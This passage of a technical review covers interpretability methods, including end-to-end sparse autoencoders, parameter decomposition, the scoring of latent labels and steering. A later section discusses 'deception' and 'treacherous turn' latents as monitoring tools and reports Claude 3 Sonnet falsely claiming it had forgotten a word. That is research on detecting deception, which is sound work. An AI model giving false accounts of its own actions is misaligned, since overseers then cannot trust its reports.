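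The reconstructions still lost a lot of information. Substituting them for the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 25 to 40, an increase of about 0.47 in the loss. The remedies the researchers proposed included training the autoencoder to minimise the change in the model's output, an idea Apollo took up the following year.

### What squared error rewards

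Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that an ordinary autoencoder may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. Three of the paper's four authors, including Sharkey, were at Apollo.

A model with two numbers in its activation illustrates the problem. Suppose the first number is +10 for text from web forums and −10 for everything else, and no later layer uses it. The second is +1 or −1 and determines whether the model predicts "is" or "are". If the two vary independently and each value is equally common, the first number accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance.

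An autoencoder with room for only one of the two directions gets the lower squared error by keeping the first. It explains 99% of the variance, and the model can no longer choose the verb. An autoencoder that keeps the second direction explains 1% of the variance and leaves every prediction unchanged. The KL divergence ranks them the other way round. For original probabilities p and altered probabilities q, it is

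Σ p ln(p/q)

If the model normally gives the right verb a probability of 90%, and this falls to 50% without the second number, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the first number is dropped instead, the divergence is zero.

Braun and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small whose exact value has little effect on the model's output at positions after the first token. Before layer 10, the activations vary most along this direction, which takes extreme values on the first token of a text and smaller outliers on end-of-text markers. The researchers replaced the component along this direction, at every position after the first, with its value from an unrelated text. This changed the model's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading principal components they tested.

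The ordinary autoencoder still reproduced this direction faithfully. It also had a large cluster of latents that pointed partly away from the direction. On a map of both autoencoders' latents, that region held 593 from the ordinary autoencoder and 2 from the one trained on the model's output.

Dictionaries keep splitting latents into narrower ones as they grow. Squared error does not separate the distinctions the model needs from those it ignores, so an autoencoder may use much of its capacity on the latter. The choice of error measure would matter less if the model used a small, fixed set of features, because a large enough dictionary would find them all.

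### Three training objectives

Apollo's method keeps the encoder, the decoder and the L1 penalty of a standard autoencoder. For each batch of text, the researchers run the language model once and record its output probabilities. They then run it again with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the activations at one layer. They train the autoencoder to reduce the KL divergence between the two outputs. Gradients pass back through the later layers to the autoencoder, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

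The team compared three losses. In each, f is the list of latent values and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty:

- Local: ‖x − x̂‖² + φ‖f‖₁
- End-to-end: KL + φ‖f‖₁
- End-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL + φ‖f‖₁ + (β/(L − l)) Σₖ ‖xᵏ − x̂ᵏ‖²

The local loss is the ordinary one. In the last formula, the autoencoder sits at layer l of a model with L layers, and the sum runs over the layers after l. xᵏ is the original activation at layer k, x̂ᵏ is the activation there when the model runs on the reconstruction, and β weights the differences between the two. There is no reconstruction term at layer l, so the autoencoder can drop information the later layers don't use.

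Most of the experiments used GPT-2 small and dictionaries of 46,080 latents, trained on about 410 million tokens of web text. To compare the designs fairly, the researchers picked three autoencoders at layer 6 that raised the model's loss by similar amounts, from an original value of 3.139:

| Training | Active latents per token | Live latents | Rise in loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
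| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

The end-to-end autoencoder needed 40% as many active latents as the local one for the same loss. The version with downstream reconstruction needed about half as many as the local one, used a dictionary little more than half the size, and raised the loss slightly less. The reductions in active latents were similar at layers 2 and 10.

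Training on the output took two to three and a half times as long as local training, but the extra computing time does not explain the gain, because local autoencoders did not noticeably improve with larger dictionaries or twice the data.

These comparisons favour the end-to-end designs in one respect, because the measure of success is close to the loss they were trained on. Braun and colleagues considered this objection and replied that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a reasonable argument for choosing the objective, but it doesn't show that the resulting latents are the model's own features. The other measurements are more informative about that.

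The researchers used an automated method to score the interpretability of about 200 latents per dictionary. The downstream and local versions did equally well when they had similar numbers of active latents. When the researchers matched them on loss instead, the downstream version scored 0.08 higher at layer 2, 0.10 higher at layer 6, and about the same at layer 10.

The dictionaries also divided text differently. The local autoencoder had separate latents for the word "by" in phrases like "led by", "killed by" and "Directed by", while the downstream version had broader latents that responded to "by" or "from" in many settings. The local autoencoder's directions were also closer together, which suggests more splitting. In one region of the map, though, the downstream version had 48 latents, mostly for end-of-text markers and line breaks, and the local autoencoder had only 2.

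### A different route to the same output

Pure end-to-end training constrains only the final probabilities, and a network can often reach the same probabilities in more than one way. Suppose a later layer has two neurons that both make "Paris" more likely. One responds to a direction for capital cities and the other to a direction for French writers, and the model's activations on a given sentence contain only the first direction. A reconstruction could replace the first direction with the second and leave the output probabilities unchanged. The KL divergence would be zero, but anyone who studied the latents would wrongly conclude that the model had represented French writers.

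Braun and colleagues saw signs of such detours. The pure end-to-end autoencoder changed the activations at every later layer much more than the local one did, although the model's output was about as good. It also learned quite different directions when they retrained it from another random start, as expected if many sets of latents lead to the same output. The local and downstream versions each learned similar directions both times.

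Part of the mismatch is in length. At layer 6, for tokens after the first, the pure end-to-end reconstructions averaged 31% of the length of the original activations, compared with 92% for the local autoencoder. Attention and MLP blocks rescale their input, so a shorter vector has much the same effect on them. But the later layers add their updates at full size, so the old information in the residual stream becomes too small relative to the new. Correcting for length improved the match considerably, but the pure end-to-end version still matched less closely than the local one.

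The downstream terms largely fixed this. In the later layers, the downstream version's errors were almost the same as the local version's. However, the terms also reintroduce squared error, so training rewards reconstructing a direction with high variance in layer 9 even if no later layer uses it. The researchers acknowledged that these terms could encourage less important latents. They also did not search widely for the best weighting, so the results show that the combination works but not how well it could work.

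### Features of the activations and features of the model

By the end of 2024, Apollo's interpretability team doubted that any method for decomposing activations would be enough. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in one layer's data, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. They expect methods that study each layer in isolation to find features of the activations, and give four examples of how these can differ from features of the model.

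In the first, a model receives pairs of numbers (x, y) that fall on a complicated curve, but it treats x and y as unrelated. The curve still appears in the activations because it is in the data, so an autoencoder can describe it in detail without learning anything about the model. Real text contains many regularities that a finite model has not learned to use. If autoencoders mostly captured such regularities, latents from an untrained network might look as clear as those from a trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports in its title that automated scores do not distinguish the two.

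In the second example, an autoencoder might cover a curve with 500 latents, one per short segment, while the model covers it with 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely in the few places that matter for its task. Both dictionaries are sparse, but few of their entries will match.

The third is that an autoencoder trained for sparsity can learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Its features are then "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", two of which are active at a time. An autoencoder can be sparser with one latent for each combination. If "red" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, their sum has length 1.41, so the L1 penalty is 1.41λ for a single "red square" latent and 2λ for two separate latents. End-to-end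 training doesn't solve this, because both dictionaries leave the model's output unchanged and the penalty is still lower for the combinations.

The way a layer computes something can also produce directions that look like features. For example, ten neurons can approximate x² if each computes a simple bent line and the next layer adds these up with suitable weights. The next layer uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of these neurons, the weighted sum that gives x², and the activations alone don't show which direction that is. In a large layer where many such groups of neurons overlap, an autoencoder would find directions that activate on sensible-looking texts but don't match anything the next layer uses.

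One reader of the post defended studying activations by pointing out that researchers can change a latent and see whether the output responds, which would expose many directions that the model ignores. The authors agreed that this gives some evidence, but thought it could not distinguish a true feature from a direction close to one. Another reader argued that a person who finds a "red square" latent has still learned something true about what the model represents, even if the model stores colour and shape separately. On this view, researchers are translating the model's representations into human concepts, and a translation may group things differently.

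The authors answered that the same defence would apply to neurons. A layer's neurons represent its activation perfectly, so every feature is some combination of them, and the purpose of a decomposition is to find which combinations the model uses. This reply is strong against anyone who wants to trace the model's computation, but weaker against someone who only wants to know which concepts are present, since "red square" is much easier to read than a list of neuron values. The authors conceded that they had no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes the word "may".

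### Decomposing the weights

The post lists several ways to give a method more information about the model, including end-to-end autoencoders and crosscoders, but its authors doubted that any public technique dealt with all four examples. Apollo Research had meanwhile begun to work on the weights directly because, as its *18-month update* (2024) explains, finding a feature does not show how the network's parameters compute it.

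Parameter decomposition writes the network's weights as a sum of components. In its current form, each component belongs to one weight matrix and consists of two vectors, v and u. It reads the incoming activation along v and writes the result along u. Take a matrix made of two components:

- v₁ = (1, 0), u₁ = (0, 2)
- v₂ = (0, 1), u₂ = (1, 0)

For the input (3, 0), the first component reads 3 and writes (0, 6). The second reads 0 and writes nothing, so deleting it would not change the output for this input. The method looks for a set of components of which very few are needed on any one token, so the rest can be deleted for that token.

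Apollo's first version required far too much computation, because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the smaller pieces, called subcomponents, which each have one v and one u. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method still allows for superposition.

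A decomposition could give the right outputs without reflecting how the network works if it had a separate component for every text in the training data, each built to produce the right output for that text. To prevent this, the output must stay right when the unneeded components are removed in any combination, fully or partly. These made-up components fail that test because the output is right when all but one are switched off, but wrong when a few others are left on. The same rule means that components that cancel each other still count as needed. If one raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the prediction.

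Nobody can test every combination, so the 2025 method tried random ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version, which also searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains the components to withstand them. A second network predicts how much each subcomponent matters on each token. The main training signal is the KL divergence between the original output and the altered one, as in Apollo's end-to-end autoencoders.

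That work no longer comes from Apollo. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey now publish from Goodfire, an interpretability company. MATS's profile *Lee Sharkey* lists Sharkey as a principal investigator there. In December 2024, Apollo hoped to expand its interpretability team and become a centre for testing interpretability methods outside the large AI companies. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* describes teams for scheming (AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims), monitoring coding agents and governance, but mentions no interpretability team.

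### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile. They started with 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 remained in use, and on average 205 mattered for any one token.

With all the subcomponents switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, almost the original 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when the researchers weakened the unneeded ones at random, and to 2.94 when they removed them. The last figure corresponds to about 12% of the model's training by the compute-equivalent measure. OpenAI's autoencoder scored 10% for a single layer, though of a much larger model. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that such comparisons are rough.

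They also compared the subcomponents with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict an MLP's output from its input. Transcoders kept adding live latents as their dictionaries grew, while the new method settled at 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents in four runs spanning an eightfold range of capacity. If this holds in larger models, the number of subcomponents could reflect a property of the model, unlike the number of latents in an autoencoder.

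A judge model rated the subcomponents about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored very small importance values. Transcoders trained end-to-end were rated less coherent. Braun and colleagues had found no such loss of coherence in their autoencoders in 2024, so the effect of training on the output may depend on the design.

Some of the clearest results concern attention, which autoencoders have struggled to break down. An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, and researchers usually study each head separately. In this model's second layer, a pair of subcomponents with weights spread across several heads made those heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents in the same matrix had little effect.

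The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that activates on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon, and replaced the direction it writes with the one for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples did better than the manual edit on nearby text but worse on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the case as cherry-picked, because the model had several subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

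The greatest weakness is in the safeguard. A 20-step search for harmful combinations produced a KL divergence of 0.83, but a 320-step search raised it to 40. Removing some sets of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore wrecks the output. The researchers don't want complete resistance to such searches, since a thorough search can exploit small accidental effects in any network, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

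On the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. A set of 14 subcomponents reproduces this prediction when everything else is turned off, but fails completely when the search is allowed to turn other parts back on. The set is therefore a very incomplete account of how the model closes brackets. Two of the 14 are still clearly important, since deleting them from the original model cuts the probability to 0.046.

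### Tying weights back to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that the same weight matrix can be written as many different sums of components, and that the weights alone don't show which of them the model uses. They propose using activations to choose among them. One reply to Chughtai and Bushnaq had made a related point about meaning, that someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still can't say whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

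Their method uses a single encoder. Its latents reconstruct the residual stream, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but each latent also switches one weight component on or off, so the latent shows when that component is in use. The active components together must reproduce the output of the matrix being studied.

Cao and colleagues tested this on one matrix in each of three models and compared it with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. In each trial, a judge model received four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and had to identify the one that doesn't. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

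| Model | Cao and colleagues | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, the components from the purely weight-based method were close to unreadable, and ignoring weak activations did not help. The components also overlapped heavily on Gemma. Cao and colleagues attribute these results to the training signal, which has to travel back through many layers from the model's final output. But adding a local reconstruction loss to the weight-based method raised its scores only slightly, to 0.25 and 0.24 on the larger models, so this distance cannot be the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues ran the method themselves, on single matrices, and their settings may explain some of its poor results.

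In another test, they removed components from the weights and measured whether this affected only the chosen features. On Qwen3-8B, their edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as edits to random components, while the rival method's were 0.9 times as well targeted. The test used the latents of a separate sparse autoencoder as its features, which suits a method built around such latents.

They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and returned to the indirect object task that Cunningham and colleagues had used. Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved, including some that detect a repeated name and others that keep the model from repeating it. The decomposition recovered components for these steps without task labels. Deleting one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that steers the model away from the repeated name. Some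 components were coarser than the mechanism they belonged to, such as one for any token that follows a name.

The method brings back part of what Apollo objected to in 2024. Its components must reproduce a matrix's output with low squared error, so training can favor directions that no later layer uses. The method also doesn't require that unneeded components be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding the rival method's requirements but left them out because the effects were mixed or harmful.

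## How a latent gets its label, and how labels go wrong

All the training methods described so far produce a numbered list of latents. Latent 31,164,353 in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, consists of an encoder row, a bias and a decoder direction. The loss doesn't refer to bridges or San Francisco, so training can't produce a description. Researchers call it the Golden Gate Bridge latent because its value is highest on text about the bridge.

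Researchers apply human concepts to a latent after training. They choose which texts to search, a person or a model picks a phrase for what the activating texts have in common, and someone then judges whether new texts fit that phrase. Each of these choices can change the label without changing the direction.

### Writing the label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure for labelling latents. They ran a language model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed the strength of each activation. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote a short description. It described one latent as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". At their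 prices, labelling a million latents would cost about $200. Latents that respond to a pattern spanning a long stretch of text probably get poor labels, because 32 tokens are too few to show it.

The choice of passages strongly affects the label. When the team used only the strongest activations, the labels were concise and specific but often didn't fit the weaker ones. Sampling from the whole range produced labels that covered more activations but were sometimes too broad to mean much. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range.

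### Simulation scoring

A label is a hypothesis, so it needs a test on texts that the labeller has not seen. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that Cunningham and colleagues later used on latents. GPT-4 uses a neuron's label to predict its value on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, from about 0 for a useless label to 1 for a perfect match.

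GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI, over 1,000 of these labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised the label based on the neuron's values on them.

A wrong label can still get a high score. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that each score came from only ten texts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can expose the mistake only if one of the texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance that five random texts include one is about 0.5%, and in nearly all other cases the wrong label gets a perfect score.

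Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and placed them in sentences. Only 64% of these activated the neuron. The team also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron, and the labels covered only half of what they found. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores were no more accurate than the rest.

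### Twenty good examples and 900 bad ones

The strongest examples can be very misleading. Suppose a latent labeled "volcanoes" activates 1,000 times in a large sample of text. Its 20 strongest activations are all on text about volcanoes, but only 80 of the other 980 are. The remaining 900 are on unrelated text, such as recipes and tax advice. The sample mentions volcanoes 120 times, and the latent is active on 100 of those mentions.

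Precision, which Anthropic's team called specificity, is the share of activations that are about the concept. Recall, which it called sensitivity, is the share of the concept's occurrences that the latent catches:

Precision = 100 / 1,000 = 10%

Recall = 100 / 120 = 83%

Someone who reads only the top 20 texts sees no errors. Recall also makes the latent look like a good detector, because it doesn't count the 900 activations on other subjects. (A latent that was active on every token would have a recall of 100%.) Precision does count those 900 activations, but it doesn't count the 20 missed mentions. It also treats weak and strong activations alike, so it doesn't show that the strongest ones are all correct.

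These figures treat the latent as a detector of the concept. Huang and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, instead treat the label as a prediction of when the latent is active, which swaps precision and recall. By their definitions, the volcano label has a precision of 83% and a recall of 10%.

The volcano label is too narrow because it leaves out most of what activates the latent. Labels can also be too broad, like "the word stop" for OpenAI's "don't stop" neuron.

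Simulation scoring on strong and random texts would miss the problem with the volcano label. The five strong texts would all be about volcanoes, and the five random ones would almost certainly neither mention volcanoes nor activate the latent, so the label would correctly predict the activations in both groups.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced predicting exact activation values with simpler tasks. In detection scoring, a model reads the label and a passage and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens. A label that gives the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so the two tests complement each other.

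They tested each label on 100 passages that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that don't. The volcano label fits only about 10 of the activating passages and correctly excludes nearly all of the others, so its accuracy would be about 55%, barely better than guessing.

Both tests are also much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B would cost about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also had people rate 81 labels. Fuzzing matched these ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, while detection (0.59) did about as well as simulation (0.60).

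Random passages are easy to rule out, however, and a vague label such as "science" may be enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder cases, in which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. Two models write the labels, and each tests the other's labels.

### High scores without the label

A high score is evidence for a label only if the scorer needed the label to get it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for open dictionaries. In passages that activate a latent, the site's software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest, an average of 1.9 tokens. In the other passages, it marks the same number of tokens in every passage within a test, and that number averages 3.6.

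This difference reveals the answer. A rule that counts marks and uses the second number is 96.9% accurate, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that had read the labels were 83.8% accurate.

Most of the activating passages on Neuronpedia have the latent's highest value on the middle token, so predicting a peak there every time, without reading the text or the label, gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the latent's actual values. On a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's original neuron data, GPT-4's simulations scored an average of 0.16. Predicting each text's true average value for every token in it would have scored 0.29.

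The language models may not have used these clues. When Chen removed the difference in marks, the accuracy of one of the original scorers and the gap between two dictionaries stayed the same. On newly cut passages without the position clue, a commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real values when it was given the right labels and 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones, so labels do contain real information. But a score of 84% doesn't show how much, and Chen recommends also reporting the best score a rule can get without the label. The results don't show that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong.

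### Agents that revise their labels

The newest methods repeatedly test and revise each label. *SAGE* (2025) uses one model to propose labels, another to write texts that should activate the latent, and others to examine the results and accept, reject or refine each label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps several competing labels and tests each on 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not.

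Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, report the best scores so far, using an agent they tested on latents for Gemma 2 2B. To score a label, a model writes some texts that fit it and others that narrowly miss. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting texts that activate the latent and the share of near misses that don't, so it is low if either share is low. They compared their agent with *SAGE* and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent.

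| Method | Latents tested | Score | Tokens used per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAGE* | 100 | 78.3% | 0.8 million |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 | 91.4% | 0.8 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 13.3 million |

A general-purpose agent can write slightly better labels at about 17 times the cost, although 25 latents are too few to be sure that the labels are better.

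These scores are based on texts that a model generated from the label. The volcano latent is active on 83% of volcano texts. If it stayed inactive on all the near misses, such as texts about earthquakes, it would score 91%, even though nine-tenths of its activations in ordinary text have nothing to do with volcanoes. The agent can look at real activating passages while it writes the label, which may prevent such mistakes, but the score is still calculated only from the generated texts.

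Liu and colleagues also labelled each latent's effect on the model's output. In their example, a latent activates on text about cats and makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Among latents with reliable labels for both input and output, the two labels differed in meaning for 70.7%. A label based on activating texts may therefore not describe what steering with the latent will do.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

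*Scaling Monosemanticity* checked the label "Golden Gate Bridge" by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations on a scale from 0 (text unrelated to the label) to 3 (text the label cleanly identifies). The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The labels for the brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure latents also fit less well at weaker activations. The paper chose all four latents for their simple meanings, so they are not typical of the dictionary.

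The team suggested several causes. The model might encode confidence, or closeness to the central idea, in the strength of an activation. The autoencoder might separate concepts imperfectly, or other features with overlapping directions might interfere. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by a researcher whose team had also trained sparse autoencoders, objected to naming a latent after the Golden Gate Bridge. By Anthropic's own ratings, the text at a median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations, and compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Anthropic had shown examples from evenly spaced ranges of activation strength. The critic wanted it to also report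 the share of all activations in each range, because a range near the top may hold very few.

Anthropic's team had already given the main reply, that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They didn't expect very weak activations to mean much, and had also found that setting small values to zero could make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. Below the post, one commenter agreed that researchers should not interpret a latent by its strongest examples alone, but proposed weighting each activation by its strength. The commenter added that removing weak activations still damages the model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones.

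Weighting activations by strength can greatly change the result. Suppose the volcano latent averages 9 on its 100 correct activations and 0.5 on the other 900. The correct ones add up to 900 and the others to 450, so volcanoes account for 67% of the total strength but only 10% of the activations.

Which figure matters depends on how the latent is used. In its experiments on behaviour, Anthropic fixed the bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, so the evidence from strong activations is the most relevant there. Weak activations matter more for an alarm, such as the critic's example of a system that shuts down an AI whenever the "code error" latent is active. That system would produce many false alarms. Ignoring weak activations would reduce them, but would also miss more real errors. For example, if a threshold left the volcano latent with 80 correct activations and 10 wrong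 ones, its precision would rise to 89% and its recall would fall from 83% to 67%.

Nobody in this exchange measured how often the bridge latent fails to activate on text about the bridge. Anthropic had checked only that it activates on one encyclopedia sentence in several languages. The critic proposed testing this by searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the latent's value each time the phrase appears.

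### Labels that change with the dataset

The strongest examples also depend on which texts the researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. The top sentences from a collection of novels were about characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who searched only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a misleading label.

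Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers annotated the top ten sentences for 25 neurons, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random, and found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across four datasets. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the top sets for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

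Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences come from a different cluster in each. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents that theme. The same problem arises when autoencoders trained on random models produce latents that seem to have clear labels.

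Sparse latents differ from BERT's neurons, and the results for them are mixed. Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the latents in a large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B activated fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens of one web dataset. The share was 15% with the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data. So the choice of text determines whether some latents have enough examples to label. But using the autoencoder's own training data instead of another dataset made little difference to the labels' average score. This is reassuring for broad collections of web text, but much less so for a narrow one, such as a set of Quora questions.

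### Words and positions mistaken for ideas

Some latents detect a particular word but are labeled with an idea that often accompanies it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, show a latent that is active on "wait" when a model stops to reconsider its reasoning. Someone who read only transcripts of reasoning might label it "backtracking", but it is also active on "wait" in text that contains no reasoning.

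Researchers can check whether a latent represents backtracking or the word "wait" by testing it on sentences that contain one without the other. A latent for backtracking should be active on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" but not on "Please wait by the entrance."

Wang and colleagues estimated how many latents meet a stricter standard than having a recognisable pattern. They randomly sampled 1,000 latents from an autoencoder trained on single tokens of Qwen3.5-9B and collected ten strong examples of each from different documents. A latent passed if at least six examples shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation mark, could explain. Only 17.2% passed. The rest could include latents with no clear meaning as well as word detectors.

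When the team trained an autoencoder on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, the share rose to 34.8%. After they removed the telltale words from reasoning transcripts, this autoencoder still detected 66% of the backtracking, while the token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. Averaging makes it harder for a latent to depend on one word, as Der and colleagues had also found with whole conversation turns.

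Several of Claude 3 Sonnet's latents respond to the same token for different reasons. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active were for:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

A sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge activates all five latents, so it can't show which one is the bridge latent. Researchers can identify it by testing all five on texts about other bridges and other landmarks.

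Position can be just as misleading. Anthropic's team also found latents that activate at a particular place in a list, whether the items are numbers, letters or first names. One of the test lists included the words "haiku", "sonnet" and "opus". A labeller who saw only lists like this one might reasonably but wrongly label the latent "poetry".

### Three claims about a "deception" latent

The consequences of a wrong or overstretched label are greatest when it suggests that the model is dangerous. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries include latents with labels such as secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding time while hiding one's strength. Someone who sees such a latent activate could mean any of three things by calling it a deception latent:

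- The latent responds to deceptive text or to text about deception.
- The model represents deception.
- The model is deceiving someone.

Measuring the precision and recall of a latent's activations can show whether it responds to text that fits its label. The top examples for the "treacherous turns" latent include a company that changes its conduct after a takeover and a prosecutor who need not keep a promise. These examples support the label, but they describe what people and companies do, not anything the model did.

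To show that the model represents deception, researchers need more varied examples. The latent should respond to a lie that contains no words such as "secret" or "trick", and stay inactive when those words appear in an honest context. Researchers also need to change the direction and observe the effect, to show that later layers use it. Even strong evidence that the model represents deception would not be alarming in itself.

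An active "deception" latent can't establish that the model is deceiving someone in a particular exchange. To deceive a user, a model must at least give a false impression while having information that contradicts it. The latent might be just as active while the model summarises a spy novel or warns a user about fraud.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against treating these claims as the same. A model can know about lies without being able to tell them, and can be able to tell them without "actually lying in the real world". The same problem arose when the team asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?" The active latents included one for artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The researchers wrote that this doesn't imply malicious goals. A model might use such a latent to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless, just as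 it might use latents for emotions to say that it has no emotions.

In one experiment, the team asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed that it had. A transformer cannot delete text from the conversation it is reading, so the researchers knew the claim was false without relying on a latent's label. The latent that stood out to them just before Sonnet's answer was one for internal conflicts and dilemmas.

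## Testing a latent by changing it

A label usually describes the text on which a latent is active. To find out how the latent affects the model's output, researchers change its value while the model runs and compare the result with an ordinary run.

### Fixing, adding and ablating

To fix latent i at a chosen value c, researchers run the activation x through the autoencoder, replace the latent's value fᵢ with c, and decode. They then add back the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, so the model continues with

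x′ = x̂ + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ + e

Because x̂ + e is the original activation, this simplifies to

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Suppose x is (3, 1) and the autoencoder rebuilds it as (2.6, 0.8). One active latent has direction (1, 0) and value 2. Setting that latent to 5 adds three times its direction to x, which becomes (6, 1).

Without the error term, the result would be (5.6, 0.8). Even setting the latent to 2, its existing value, would change the activation from (3, 1) to (2.6, 0.8). Researchers could not then separate the latent's effect from the damage the autoencoder does, which was large even for OpenAI's biggest autoencoder.

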